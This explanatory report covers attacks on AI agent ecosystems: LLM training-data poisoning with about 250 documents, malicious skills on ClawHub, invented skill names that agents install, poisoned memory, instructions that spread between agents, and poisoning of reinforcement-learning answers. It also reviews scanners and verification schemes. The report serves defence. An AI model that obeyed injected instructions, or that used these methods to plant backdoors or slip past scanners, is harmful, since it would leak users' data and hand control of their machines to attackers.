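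Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the success of a poisoning attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data. The team trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens (word fragments), and about 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size. For the largest model, these made up roughly 0.00016% of the training text.

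If the attack had required a fixed share of the training data, the largest dataset would have needed about 43 times as many poisoned documents as the smallest. It did not, so adding clean text didn't weaken the attack as expected. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts an already trained model to a task.

The main experiments used a simple backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A more complicated behaviour might take more documents, and later training on clean data might weaken it. The models were also trained centrally, so the experiments don't show how many documents an attacker would need if a server applied Krum or clipping to each member's updates. But an attacker wouldn't need fake identities to supply 250 documents, because one member could keep them among its own data and otherwise follow the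 training protocol.

A limit on the attackers' share of the training data is far too loose to prevent poisoning. Even if a network could keep attackers below 1% of ten million documents, they could still contribute 99,999, about 400 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to poison a model.

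## How do poisoned skills, tools and messages reach agents?

An attacker may need about 250 documents to plant a backdoor during training, but a single text can misdirect a running agent if the agent reads it and treats it as an instruction.

### Why agents follow what they read

A language model receives data and instructions as one text, and labels don't reliably separate them because the same model interprets both. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that starts to summarise a page, finds a hidden instruction to reveal confidential information, and reveals it.

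The harm from poisoned content depends on what else the agent can do. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) describes three abilities that are especially dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and communication with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a malicious page, look up a password and send it to the attacker. If the agent lacks any one of the three, this theft fails, although the agent might still delete files.

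Skills carry a greater risk, because agents are supposed to follow them. A skill is a folder of plain-language instructions for some kind of task, often with scripts and reference files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen agent products now support it. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, explain that an agent loads a skill in stages:

1. When it starts, it reads the name and description of every installed skill.
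2. When a request seems to match a description, it reads that skill's full instructions.
3. During the task, it opens the reference files and runs the scripts it needs.

A malicious description can therefore influence an agent that never uses the skill. In the third stage, the model normally receives only a script's output, not its code. Security researchers at Cato CTRL demonstrated this risk with a skill for making GIF images. Its script ran ransomware, which encrypted the user's files, while the agent received harmless output. The user had approved the skill once, and the software did not require approval again.

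Earlier extensions were more restricted. ChatGPT plugins ran on their providers' servers, accepted only predefined types of request, and had to pass a review. Few developers or users adopted them, and OpenAI shut them down in April 2024. Skills became popular partly because anyone who can write instructions can make one.

Harmful text can reach an agent by four main routes:

| Route | How the text arrives | What can remain after the source is gone |
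|---|---|---|
| Installed skills and tools | The principal or the agent installs a package | Copies of the package and any changes its scripts made |
| Retrieved documents | The agent opens a page, email or file during a task | Anything the agent saved |
| Long-term or shared memory | The agent stores text and reads it again later | The stored entry |
| Messages from other agents | Another agent sends a request, reply or post | Anything the recipient saved or passed on |

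### Malicious skills on ClawHub

ClawHub is the main marketplace for OpenClaw skills. In January 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish there, and nobody had to review the code. The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy CERT.

Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 Malicious ClawedBot Skills Found by the Bot They Were Targeting* (2026) describes an audit of all 2,857 skills then on the marketplace. An OpenClaw agent did much of the work, and a human researcher confirmed every finding. They found 341 malicious skills (12%) and traced 335 of them to one campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc. Much of the campaign relied on deceiving people rather than models. The skills posed as useful tools, such as cryptocurrency trackers and video summarisers, and their documentation told users to install an extra program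 first. That program stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallets.

Counts of the malicious skills published by the largest account differ, mainly because they were made at different times. Antiy CERT recorded 354 uploads from it on 31 January. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) gives the same number, out of 386 malicious skills published between 31 January and 2 February. VirusTotal (2026), a malware-scanning service, had analysed 314 by 2 February and was still finding more. By 5 February, Antiy CERT had searched the marketplace's history and found 677. In total, it counted 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts, and the two largest accounts had uploaded 1,067 (90%) of them.

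Estimates of the malicious share vary even more. An audit called *ClawdPwned* found 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 2%. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate that about 17% of the skills it analysed in the first weeks were malicious. Koi had found 824 malicious skills by 16 February, when the marketplace had more than 10,700 skills, so those it found made up less than 8% even if all 824 were still available.

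The attackers hardly needed fake identities to publish these skills, because one account could upload hundreds. The largest account published 28 versions of one automatic updater and dozens of copies of other skills, so a user searching for such a tool would see many of the attacker's versions. A limit of five skills per account would have forced the attackers to use at least 237 accounts for the 1,184 packages, but they could have created all of those accounts at once and waited a week.

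Li and colleagues report that the attackers also inflated download counts and ratings to place their skills above honest ones. OpenSourceMalware counted almost 7,000 downloads for the largest account and found some of its skills among ClawHub's most downloaded. These figures are consistent with manipulation but don't separate fake downloads from downloads by real victims. Li and colleagues also describe a test by the security company Mitiga that gives clearer evidence that the method works. Mitiga's researchers published a skill on another large catalogue, skills.sh, and used coordinated activity to raise its download count and reputation score. After a developer installed the skill, it needed only four user interactions to send out the entire codebase, and the audit log stayed empty.

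### What changed after ClawHavoc

ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills in early February, but on 5 February Antiy CERT could still reach 60 of them, which had been downloaded 14,285 times in total. The marketplace also introduced a reporting system that automatically hides any skill that three users report. Each user can have up to 20 active reports.

This system counts members, so fake accounts can abuse it. Three fake accounts could hide 20 honest skills, and 525 could hide all 3,498 skills then on the marketplace, unless moderators intervened. A higher threshold would make this harder but also leave malicious skills online longer.

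According to Unit 42, ClawHub then partnered with VirusTotal to screen published skills. TechRadar's *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* reports that Unit 42 later found five more malicious skills. OpenClaw removed them and banned the accounts responsible. Two of the five carried no malware but exploited the agent's ability to make decisions to commit commission fraud. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Use External Websites to Hide in Plain Sight* describes a further campaign of more than 40 skills that kept their malware on outside websites, where the scans could not reach it.

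Removing a skill from a marketplace doesn't remove it from users' machines. In July 2026, a malicious skill on skills.sh reached more than 1.7 million installations. The platforms took it down within twelve hours of being told, but copies remained in other catalogues and on machines where users had already installed it. Li and colleagues report that the campaign used fake popularity, so the number of real victims may be lower than the installation count.

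### Names that models invent

An attacker's skill may not need to rank well if the agent guesses the wrong name for the skill it wants. Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, asked assistants to install skills by the names that ClawHub displays. An assistant has to turn the displayed name into an exact identifier, and it sometimes invents one that doesn't exist. An attacker who predicts the invented identifier can register it and wait for an assistant to request it.

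Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an unregistered name in 127 of 140 attempts. The researchers chose 14 skills whose names were likely to cause this error, so the rate for all skills would be lower. But one of the 14 was the second most downloaded skill on ClawHub. In 40 attempts with four models, no assistant installed the correct version of that skill, and 38 attempts led to the same unregistered name.

The researchers then tested on their own machines what a harmful skill with the invented name could do. Each percentage below is the share of ten trials in which the whole attack succeeded, from the agent choosing the wrong skill to carrying out the harmful action.

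| Assistant and model | Sent the conversation to the attacker | Gave the attacker control of the machine |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 Codex | 100% | 40% |
| OpenClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6 | 80% | 80% |
| ZeroClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |
| NanoClaw with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.4 did better in the last column because it was the only model that fully inspected the skill's scripts before running them, and it sometimes refused.

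Spira and colleagues informed the affected companies and software maintainers before publishing, and removed their test skills from ClawHub. They recommend that assistants always search a catalogue before installing anything, and that marketplaces reserve the names models are likely to invent. Verifying publishers would help less here, because a user who asks for a skill by name often doesn't know who should have published it.

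### Retrieved documents and memory

A harmless skill can lead an agent to harmful text. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills, in which 17,822 referred agents to untrusted outside sources for instructions. Those skills had been installed 6.7 million times. In June 2026, researchers at Air Security demonstrated such an attack. They submitted a skill to an open-source collection and advertised it on Instagram after the maintainers had reviewed and accepted it. Also after the review, they put the harmful content on an outside documentation page. Every scanner had cleared the skill, and the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

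Memory lets a brief attack have lasting effects. Many agents keep notes about their principal's preferences and earlier tasks, and read a file of standing instructions whenever they start. A malicious skill can add an instruction to that file, and the agent cannot tell that its principal didn't write it. Deleting the skill leaves the instruction in place. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill found on ClawHub that worked in a similar way through the agent's settings. After the skill was used once, every new session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again.

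If 50 agents share a memory, one poisoned entry can reach all of them. Recording the source of each entry would let an operator delete everything that came from a malicious skill. But this becomes unreliable once agents write their own conclusions into memory, because a conclusion based on poisoned text may be listed under the honest agent that wrote it.

### Instructions that spread between agents

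An infected agent can also pass an instruction on. In an experiment by Lee and Tiwari that Li and colleagues describe, a malicious instruction included a command to copy it into messages to other agents, and the agents that received it copied it too. How widely such an instruction spreads depends on how many agents each infected agent contacts and what share of them obey. If each contacts 40 others and 5% obey, each infects two more on average, and starting from one infected agent, the tenth round adds 1,024 infections. If only 2% obey, each infects 0.8 on average and the outbreak dies out.

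A defence can therefore stop an outbreak without blocking every message. But an average of 5% may mean that agents on one model nearly always obey the instruction while the rest never do. The instruction could then spread freely among the agents on that model.

Lee and Tiwari published their experiment in 2024. The same year, Chen and colleagues showed that poisoned entries in an agent's knowledge base could redirect it in many later sessions. Both experiments show that the mechanism works, but because of their age, their success rates are a poor guide to current models. Guo and colleagues found a ClawHub skill that rewrote an agent's goals and contained instructions to recruit other agents. Someone has therefore tried this outside the laboratory, but the finding doesn't show that it succeeded.

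### Harmful posts on Moltbook

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched nine days of posts and comments by 27,269 Moltbook agents for wording typical of attacks and found 15,915 matches. They classed 61.5% of the matches as API injection (aimed at the interfaces through which agents use other software), 31.9% as social engineering (such as appeals to break free from human control) and 3.7% as prompt injection.

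The paper concludes that social engineering is far more effective than prompt injection, but these percentages show only how often each kind of text appeared. Pattern matching also mislabels some text. The paper's main example of prompt injection is a post that describes a flaw in Moltbook's voting system and includes code to exploit it, which is a different kind of attack.

Zhang and colleagues also report that attack posts scored an average of 309 points, six times the average of 51 for other posts. Most of this difference may come from four posts that together received about 2.77 million points. Even if all 15,915 matches were posts, these four would account for 56% of the total score, and the average without them would be at most 136. The highest score, 730,718, is about 27 times the number of agents in the data, so fake votes are a more likely explanation than genuine popularity.

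The replies provide better evidence of how agents reacted. About 7.5% of replies to attack posts warned against them or reported them, 4.9% complied, and 17% discussed them as an interesting topic. But a compliant reply doesn't prove that the agent did anything harmful, and an agent that silently obeyed would not be counted. People could also post through agents' accounts, so they may have written some of the replies.

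Zhang and colleagues also found signs of coordination, such as matching names, activity times or texts, in 13.7% of agents. The largest operation used 136 agent names to post the same text for creating a cryptocurrency token 2,411 times. A group of honest agents might share a naming pattern and a timetable, but it would have little reason to post the same text so many times.

### How well do scanners work?

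Guo and colleagues tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. They collected 703 of the malicious skills from ClawHub and generated most of the rest with a language model, keeping only those that misbehaved in a test environment. The table shows results for four of the scanners. The middle columns cover two types of attack among the ClawHub skills.

| Scanner | All malicious skills caught | Malware delivery caught (609 skills) | Credential theft caught (33 skills) | Harmless skills flagged |
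|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry, with a language model | 98.4% | 97.0% | 81.8% | 937 |
| Cisco, with a language model | 92.7% | 100% | 72.7% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 72.9% | 60.6% | 620 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 99.3% | 9.1% | 4 |

VirusTotal detects known malware very well, so it would have caught most of ClawHavoc, but it misses most attacks that rely on plain-language instructions or newly written code. On the 703 skills from ClawHub alone, it caught 87.9%, because two accounts produced 81% of them and most delivered malware in the same way. A marketplace that tested scanners only on past attacks would overestimate its protection against new ones.

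The scanners that use language models catch more malicious skills but raise many false alarms. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills, of which 200 are malicious. At the measured rates, Sentry's scanner would catch about 197 of them but also flag nearly 2,300 harmless skills, which someone would have to review. VirusTotal would flag only about ten harmless skills but miss 157 malicious ones. False alarms are hard to avoid because a harmless skill may also install software, run commands or ask for a password, so the scanner has to determine whether the task justifies these actions.

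### Limiting what a skill can do

Restricting permissions can reduce the harm from skills that scanners miss. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, ran suspicious skills in an isolated environment and recorded what they did. Confirmed attacks clustered in tools that run commands, write files, install other skills or start new processes. Read-only tools produced almost none, although the agent used them often. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a very old model, so the exact rates may not apply today, but the pattern probably does because a tool that cannot change or send anything is of little use to an attacker.

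Such limits work only if the agent's software enforces them. A skill can list the tools it is allowed to use. Anthropic's Claude Code applies that list, but Li and colleagues found that the company's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, doesn't read it. A skill tested in Claude Code may therefore run without those restrictions in an agent built with the SDK. Unit 42 warns that a skill that isn't isolated from the agent gets the agent's full authority once installed, including access to any accounts the agent is signed in to.

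A signature shows who published a skill and whether anyone has changed it since, but not whether the skill is safe. The ClawHavoc publishers could have signed all 1,184 of their packages correctly. An agent that accepts only the exact version it has checked is protected from a later malicious update, but not from changes to an outside page or program that the skill loads.

A network can isolate untrusted text as well as code. For example, a model with no access to tools can read a supplier's web page and return only a price, which ordinary software checks before passing it on. An instruction hidden in the page then can't reach the agent that makes the payment, although the price may still be false. Isolation doesn't work for skills, because an agent has to follow a skill's instructions to use it. MELON, a defence against injected instructions that relies on isolation, caught only 14.4% of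 the malicious skills in Guo and colleagues' tests.

### Why one bad item is enough

A median protects a buyer from one absurd price among a hundred, but no similar rule protects an agent from one malicious skill among a hundred. The agent doesn't combine its skills into an average. It runs each one, and a single skill can steal its keys. If a share *p* of skills is malicious and an agent installs *k* at random, the chance that it gets at least one malicious skill is

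1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If 12% of skills are bad, as Koi found, an agent that installs ten at random has a 72% chance of getting at least one bad one. If 2% are bad, the chance is 18%. If the marketplace starts at 12% and removes everything that Sentry's scanner flags, it falls to about 3%. Real agents don't choose at random, and fake popularity makes them more likely to install a bad skill.

Reading sources in isolation can make averaging useful again for some tasks. If a separate model reads each of ten price pages and software takes the median of the ten answers, a poisoned page affects only one of them. An attacker then needs to control about half the pages, so it matters again whether the pages come from independent parties.

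For skills, identity checks mainly limit how often an attacker can try. Sentry's scanner misses about one malicious skill in 62, so an attacker with unlimited free accounts can keep submitting skills until one gets through. If every publisher needed a credential that cost $30, the highest price in reports of World ID sales, and lost it after the first detected attempt, an attacker would spend about $1,850 on average to get one skill past Sentry. With VirusTotal, which misses most of these skills, the attacker would spend about $38 on the first and only about $8 on each later one, because a credential stays valid until the scanner catches a skill. An attacker can avoid most of these losses by privately testing skills against the same scanner before submitting them.

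A credential requirement without good scanning would hardly have slowed ClawHavoc. Twelve credentials at $30 each would have cost $360, less than a month's rent for the malware the campaign used on Macs, which Koi puts at $500 to $1,000. Bans would also need human review, because at its measured false-positive rate the scanner would wrongly flag nearly a quarter of legitimate skills. Identity checks also don't help once an attacker has taken over an honest publisher's account.

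## Can checking the work replace knowing the worker?

Checking what an account delivers might catch an honest publisher's hijacked account, which an identity check can't do. A network could therefore accept work from anyone and verify the results. If the checks never failed, it wouldn't matter whether 5,000 workers all had the same owner.

Some results are easy to verify. An agent that buys the prime factors of a large number can check them by multiplying them together. Running or training a model has no such shortcut, so the buyer would normally have to repeat the whole calculation it hired someone else to do.

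### Repeating the work

A buyer can give the same job to three workers picked at random and accept the majority's answer. Suppose that 30% of workers are dishonest and all return the same false answer. The buyer will then accept it 22% of the time. If 60% are dishonest, the buyer will accept it 65% of the time. An attacker who can create identities for free can control 99% of the workers, and all three workers picked will then usually be the attacker's.

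Even honest workers may return different results. Computers round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most models, add numbers in different orders depending on their design. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes how such differences can grow over a long calculation until they change a model's output.

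### Spot checks and deposits

Instead of repeating every job, a network can check a random sample and confiscate a deposit from anyone it catches. Let *p* be the probability that it detects a given fraud, *D* the deposit and *G* the gain from an undetected fraud. A cheat gains *G* with probability 1 − *p* and loses *D* with probability *p*, so cheating loses money on average if

*pD* > (1 − *p*)*G*.

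If the network checks 5% of jobs and catches every fraud in them, *p* is 0.05 and the deposit must exceed 19 times the gain. To deter a worker from saving 10 cents by running a cheaper model, the deposit must be more than $1.90. If the network catches only half the frauds in the jobs it checks, *p* falls to 0.025 and the multiple rises to 39.

A worker can gain far more from cheating than the job pays. If a backdoor in a model is worth $20,000 to a worker, the deposit must exceed $380,000, even if the job pays ten cents.

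Without a deposit, a worker can discard its identity after each fraud and start again, keeping 95% of the gain on average and risking nothing. If identities were permanent, a ban would also cost the worker its future profits, which would count towards *D*. With a gain of $1 and $15 of expected future profit, a deposit of just over $4 would be enough. A worker that can return under a new name doesn't lose that profit, so the deposit has to exceed $19. Once it does, discarding identities no longer helps, because each new one needs its own deposit, which is at the same risk.

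The network must hold the deposit until the checking period ends, or the worker will withdraw it first. It must also limit how many unchecked jobs one deposit covers. If a worker can cheat on 100 jobs before any check comes back, and keeps the gains from those that nobody checks, the deposit has to be about 96 times the gain from one job.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

A buyer with two conflicting results doesn't need a majority if it can find out which one is wrong. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe a way to do this for machine learning, developed at Gensyn, a company that works on decentralised training. A referee with little computing power, which may be the buyer itself, settles the dispute as follows:

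1. Both workers save copies of the model at intervals during training and send the referee a hash of each copy.
2. The referee finds the first pair of hashes that differ. The workers rerun only the stretch before that point and save copies more often.
3. They repeat this until they reach the single training step at which their results diverged.
4. Each worker lists the operations in that step, with hashes of the inputs and outputs, and the referee finds the first difference.
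5. If the workers agree on an operation's inputs but not its output, the referee recomputes that one operation.

If a run has 8,000 steps and the workers divide each disputed stretch into 20 equal parts, the search narrows from 8,000 steps to 400, then 20, then one. Each worker reruns 420 steps, or about 5% of the job. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources required to run the model.

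The referee always accepts the honest result if at least one worker is honest. With three workers drawn from a population that is 60% dishonest, the referee fails 22% of the time, compared with 65% for a majority vote. If 99% of the population is dishonest, the referee fails 97% of the time. An open network would do better to let anyone challenge a result, because one honest challenger is enough, however many fakes there are. But someone has to pay challengers to repeat work that is usually correct.

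The method also requires honest workers to get exactly the same numbers. Gensyn's software ensures this by fixing the order of additions. This made training a model with about a billion parameters take 67% longer on a data-centre GPU and 374% longer on an older chip. Since two workers each do the whole job, they use between 3.3 and 9.5 times as much computing time in total as ordinary training. The version that Arun and colleagues tested worked only when each worker used a single GPU, which rules out training most large models.

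### Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, or enclave, and sign a statement about which program ran. The buyer then needs only one worker and doesn't have to repeat the computation. According to *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* (2025), several prototypes have run neural networks in enclaves. But the buyer has to trust the chip's manufacturer, another of the hidden authorities that Douceur warned about. Anyone who extracts one chip's signing key can also sign statements about any number of runs that never took place.

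A cryptographic proof removes the need to trust the manufacturer too. The worker produces a short mathematical proof that it ran the stated model on the stated input, and a false result has practically no chance of passing. The obstacle is the computation needed to make the proof, which *Towards Anonymous Neural Network Inference* puts at 100 to 10,000 times the original computation and Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times or more.

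Ong and colleagues calculate that zkLLM, a proof system from 2024, would need about 23 days to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters produced a given 2,000-token answer. This assumes a separate proof for each token. A single proof for one pass over the finished text might be much faster, but it would still take minutes for an answer that the model writes in seconds.

| Method | What it assumes | Cost |
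|---|---|---|
| Majority of three workers | At least two are honest and get matching results | Three times the work |
| Spot checks | Honest checkers and a large enough deposit | The share of jobs checked |
| Disputes over one step | One honest worker and exact reproducibility | 3.3 to 9.5 times the work in Gensyn's tests with a small model |
| Secure hardware | An honest manufacturer and a safe signing key | Special chips |
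| Cryptographic proof | Sound cryptography | 100 to 10,000 times the work, or more |

### Checks in open training networks

*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) proposed an early system in which untrusted volunteers check one another. All members have the same training data, so any member can recompute another's gradient. Each member publishes a hash of its gradient before a joint random draw decides who checks whom. If a checker accuses another member, everyone recomputes the disputed gradient, and the network bans whichever of the two was wrong. Clipping limits the damage a cheating member can do before it is caught.

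In the main test, seven of 16 members attacked the training of an image-recognition model. With two checkers per step, which took an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered from every attack tested. The network usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps.

Some misconduct leaves no proof, such as refusing to send data to one member. The victim can then have the offender removed, but only by leaving as well. Each removal takes out at least one attacker and at most one honest member, so seven attackers among 16 become six among 14 at worst. If fakes were in the majority, however, they could use the same rule to remove every honest member. Newcomers must therefore compute correct gradients for a while before their work counts. This makes an attacker's influence proportional to its computing power, though it could pass the test with rented machines.

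In 2025 the company Prime Intellect used spot checks while training a model with 32 billion parameters. Outside contributors generated answers to mathematics and programming problems, and the company's own computers updated the model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). The contributors' work took about 4.5 times as much computation as the updates.

The network checked them with TOPLOC, which Ong and colleagues, most of them at Prime Intellect, had developed. As a model writes, it calculates thousands of internal numbers for each token. Every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest, which rounding affects least, in a 258-byte fingerprint. A checker runs the finished text through the same model in one pass, up to 100 times faster than writing it, and compares its numbers with the fingerprint. Recording the fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1%. Checks of random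 samples usually took less than a minute, and contributors who failed lost their deposit and their place.

Ong and colleagues report that TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision in their tests, with no false alarms. At most 28 of the 128 numbers failed to match in honest runs with different hardware or software, compared with at least 67 when the prompt was altered. They set the limit at 38 mismatches after looking at the same kind of error data, so the perfect score is weaker evidence about new cases than it seems. They also say that TOPLOC may miss small changes to a prompt or model.

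TOPLOC also can't tell which model wrote the text. A worker can have a smaller model write an answer, run that answer once through the right model and submit a genuine fingerprint. INTELLECT-2 therefore checks whether the right model would plausibly have chosen those tokens. To stop contributors from picking easy problems, it uses each contributor's network address to determine which problems they get, but someone with many addresses could still choose the one with the most convenient problems.

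### Correct answers that carry poison

INTELLECT-2 used a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The model answers each question several times, a program scores them, and training makes answers with above-average scores more likely. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes this method as essentially safe from poisoned human feedback because it uses none, but the paper assumes that a trusted provider generates the answers.

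Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, showed what can happen when untrusted members generate them. If an answer gets the mark *r*, and its group of answers has an average mark of μ and a standard deviation of σ, then the answer's weight in training is

(*r* − μ)/σ.

Suppose six of 12 answers are correct, and three of those six come from an attacker who begins each with the same planted phrase. Correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, so μ and σ are both 0.5. Each correct answer therefore gets a weight of 1 and each wrong one −1. The weight applies to every token in an answer, so training rewards the planted phrase along with the mathematics.

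In the main experiments, a quarter of the members were hostile and the models were small, with 1.5 billion parameters. The table shows what the honest members' models learned and how two defences performed. The token check rejects an answer if any of its tokens is not among the model's 50 most likely tokens at that point. The judge is a larger language model that checks each answer for errors or malicious content.

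| Planted behaviour | Without a defence | With the token check | With the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed phrase | In nearly all answers within 40 rounds | Stopped | Stopped |
| "2 + 2 = 5" | About 90% success | Not stopped | Learned at first, then unlearned after about 50 rounds |
| Code that loads the attacker's library | In over 50% of answers | Stopped | Stopped |
| Needlessly long answers | More than twice the normal length | Not stopped | Not stopped |

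The token check missed the false sum because a small model assigns "5" a fairly high probability as a continuation. In a separate test, the judge accepted 1.5% of the answers with false sums and 3.8% of those with the planted phrase, but it also rejected a quarter of correct, honest solutions. A larger judge accepted 96% of the honest solutions, but also 37% of the answers with the phrase.

An attacker needs less than a quarter of the network if members choose their own questions. The attacker then writes every answer to a question and can make half of them gibberish so that the poisoned half gets high marks. Hiding the correct answers from members doesn't help much, because the attacker can generate several answers and use the most common one.

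Blagoev and colleagues didn't test attackers who knew about the defences. The judge has to read the attacker's text, so it is also exposed to injected instructions. The researchers suggest that exact reproducibility could solve the problem in networks whose members all run the same model. If the network fixes the random numbers each member must use, only one answer is valid, and anyone can recompute it. Two of the three researchers work at Gensyn, which develops software for this. In late 2025 they knew of no network of this kind that was already paying its members.

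### Bittensor's validators

Bittensor, an open network that pays for AI work in its own currency, TAO, relies on scoring. It is divided into markets called subnets, each for one kind of work, where "miners" do the work and "validators" score it. For each miner, the network calculates the median of the validators' scores, weighted by stake, and lowers any score above the median to match it. Validators earn more when their scores agree with the median.

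This protects the scores only while honest validators hold at least half of the stake. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, analysed 64 subnets from March 2023 to February 2025. In more than half of them, fewer than 1% of wallets together held a majority of the stake. That figure somewhat exaggerates the concentration, because most wallets belonged to miners, who don't vote. But among validators alone, the top 1% held 65% of the stake in an average subnet. Lui and Sun work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI company. Their data end the day before an upgrade that changed how Bittensor values subnets.

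Rewarding agreement also gave validators a reason not to check the work. Suppose three honest validators with equal stakes give a miner 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, so the median is 0.5. A fourth validator can read the published scores and submit 0.5 in the next round without testing the miner. However many validators do this, their scores add no evidence about the miner. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* reports that validators that copied the median used to earn more per unit of stake than any honest validator.

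Bittensor's remedy is to encrypt new scores and reveal them later, so that copiers have only old scores to work from. This fails if miners' rankings rarely change. Let μ now be the cost of testing the miners in one round, *q* the probability that their scores have changed and ε the reward that a copier loses by submitting outdated ones. Copying saves μ and costs *q*ε on average, so testing pays only if

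μ < *q*ε.

*Weight Copying in Bittensor* (2024), a working paper from Bittensor's developer, Opentensor, proves a version of this with *q* = 1/2. If testing costs $1 and scores change in only one round in 100, an outdated score must cost the copier more than $100 to deter copying. The paper also suggests inserting tests with known answers. If these appear with probability *p*, it sets the penalty for failing one at around 1/*p*, which matches the spot-check condition when *p* is small.

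According to TAO Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, TrustedStake, a company that places customers' TAO with validators, claims that copiers' advantage is now negligible. But Bittensor's guide, last updated in August 2026, still tells subnet owners to make copying unprofitable. Encryption also can't stop one owner from giving the same scores through several validators.

### Bad data, matters of opinion and the choice of checkers

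A check can confirm that a worker followed instructions, but the instructions may be bad. If a buyer orders training on a dataset that contains 250 poisoned documents, two honest workers will produce the same backdoored model, and a referee will find no discrepancy. An agent in a secure enclave can obey an instruction hidden in a web page, and the chip will still correctly confirm that the right program ran.

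Much of the work agents sell has no single correct answer. Opentensor gives summaries and images as examples, and proposes "peer prediction", which judges validators' reports by comparing them with one another. But someone who owns several fake validators could coordinate their reports in advance. A language model can serve as a judge, but it may miss the same errors as the worker. Recording the verdicts on a blockchain doesn't make them more accurate because, as Zhu and colleagues point out, a ledger can't determine whether an agent's reasoning is correct or its information true.

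Someone also has to choose the checkers. Prime Intellect used its own, and Bittensor gives the most influence to the checkers with the most stake. A random draw works only if most members are honest, because an attacker that owns 99% of the identities will also get about 99% of the checkers.

Buyers using ERC-8004's validation registry would have to decide which validators to trust, because a supplier could set up validators to approve its own agents. Validators can base their verdicts on secure hardware, cryptographic proofs or repeated computation backed by a stake. Xiong and colleagues describe the registry's launch on the main networks as still pending in May 2026.

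A buyer can avoid this choice by checking the work itself, but many agents lack the hardware. Checking an answer with TOPLOC is up to 100 times faster than generating it, yet the checker still needs a machine that can run the same model. An agent that buys answers because it has no such machine has to rely on someone else's check.
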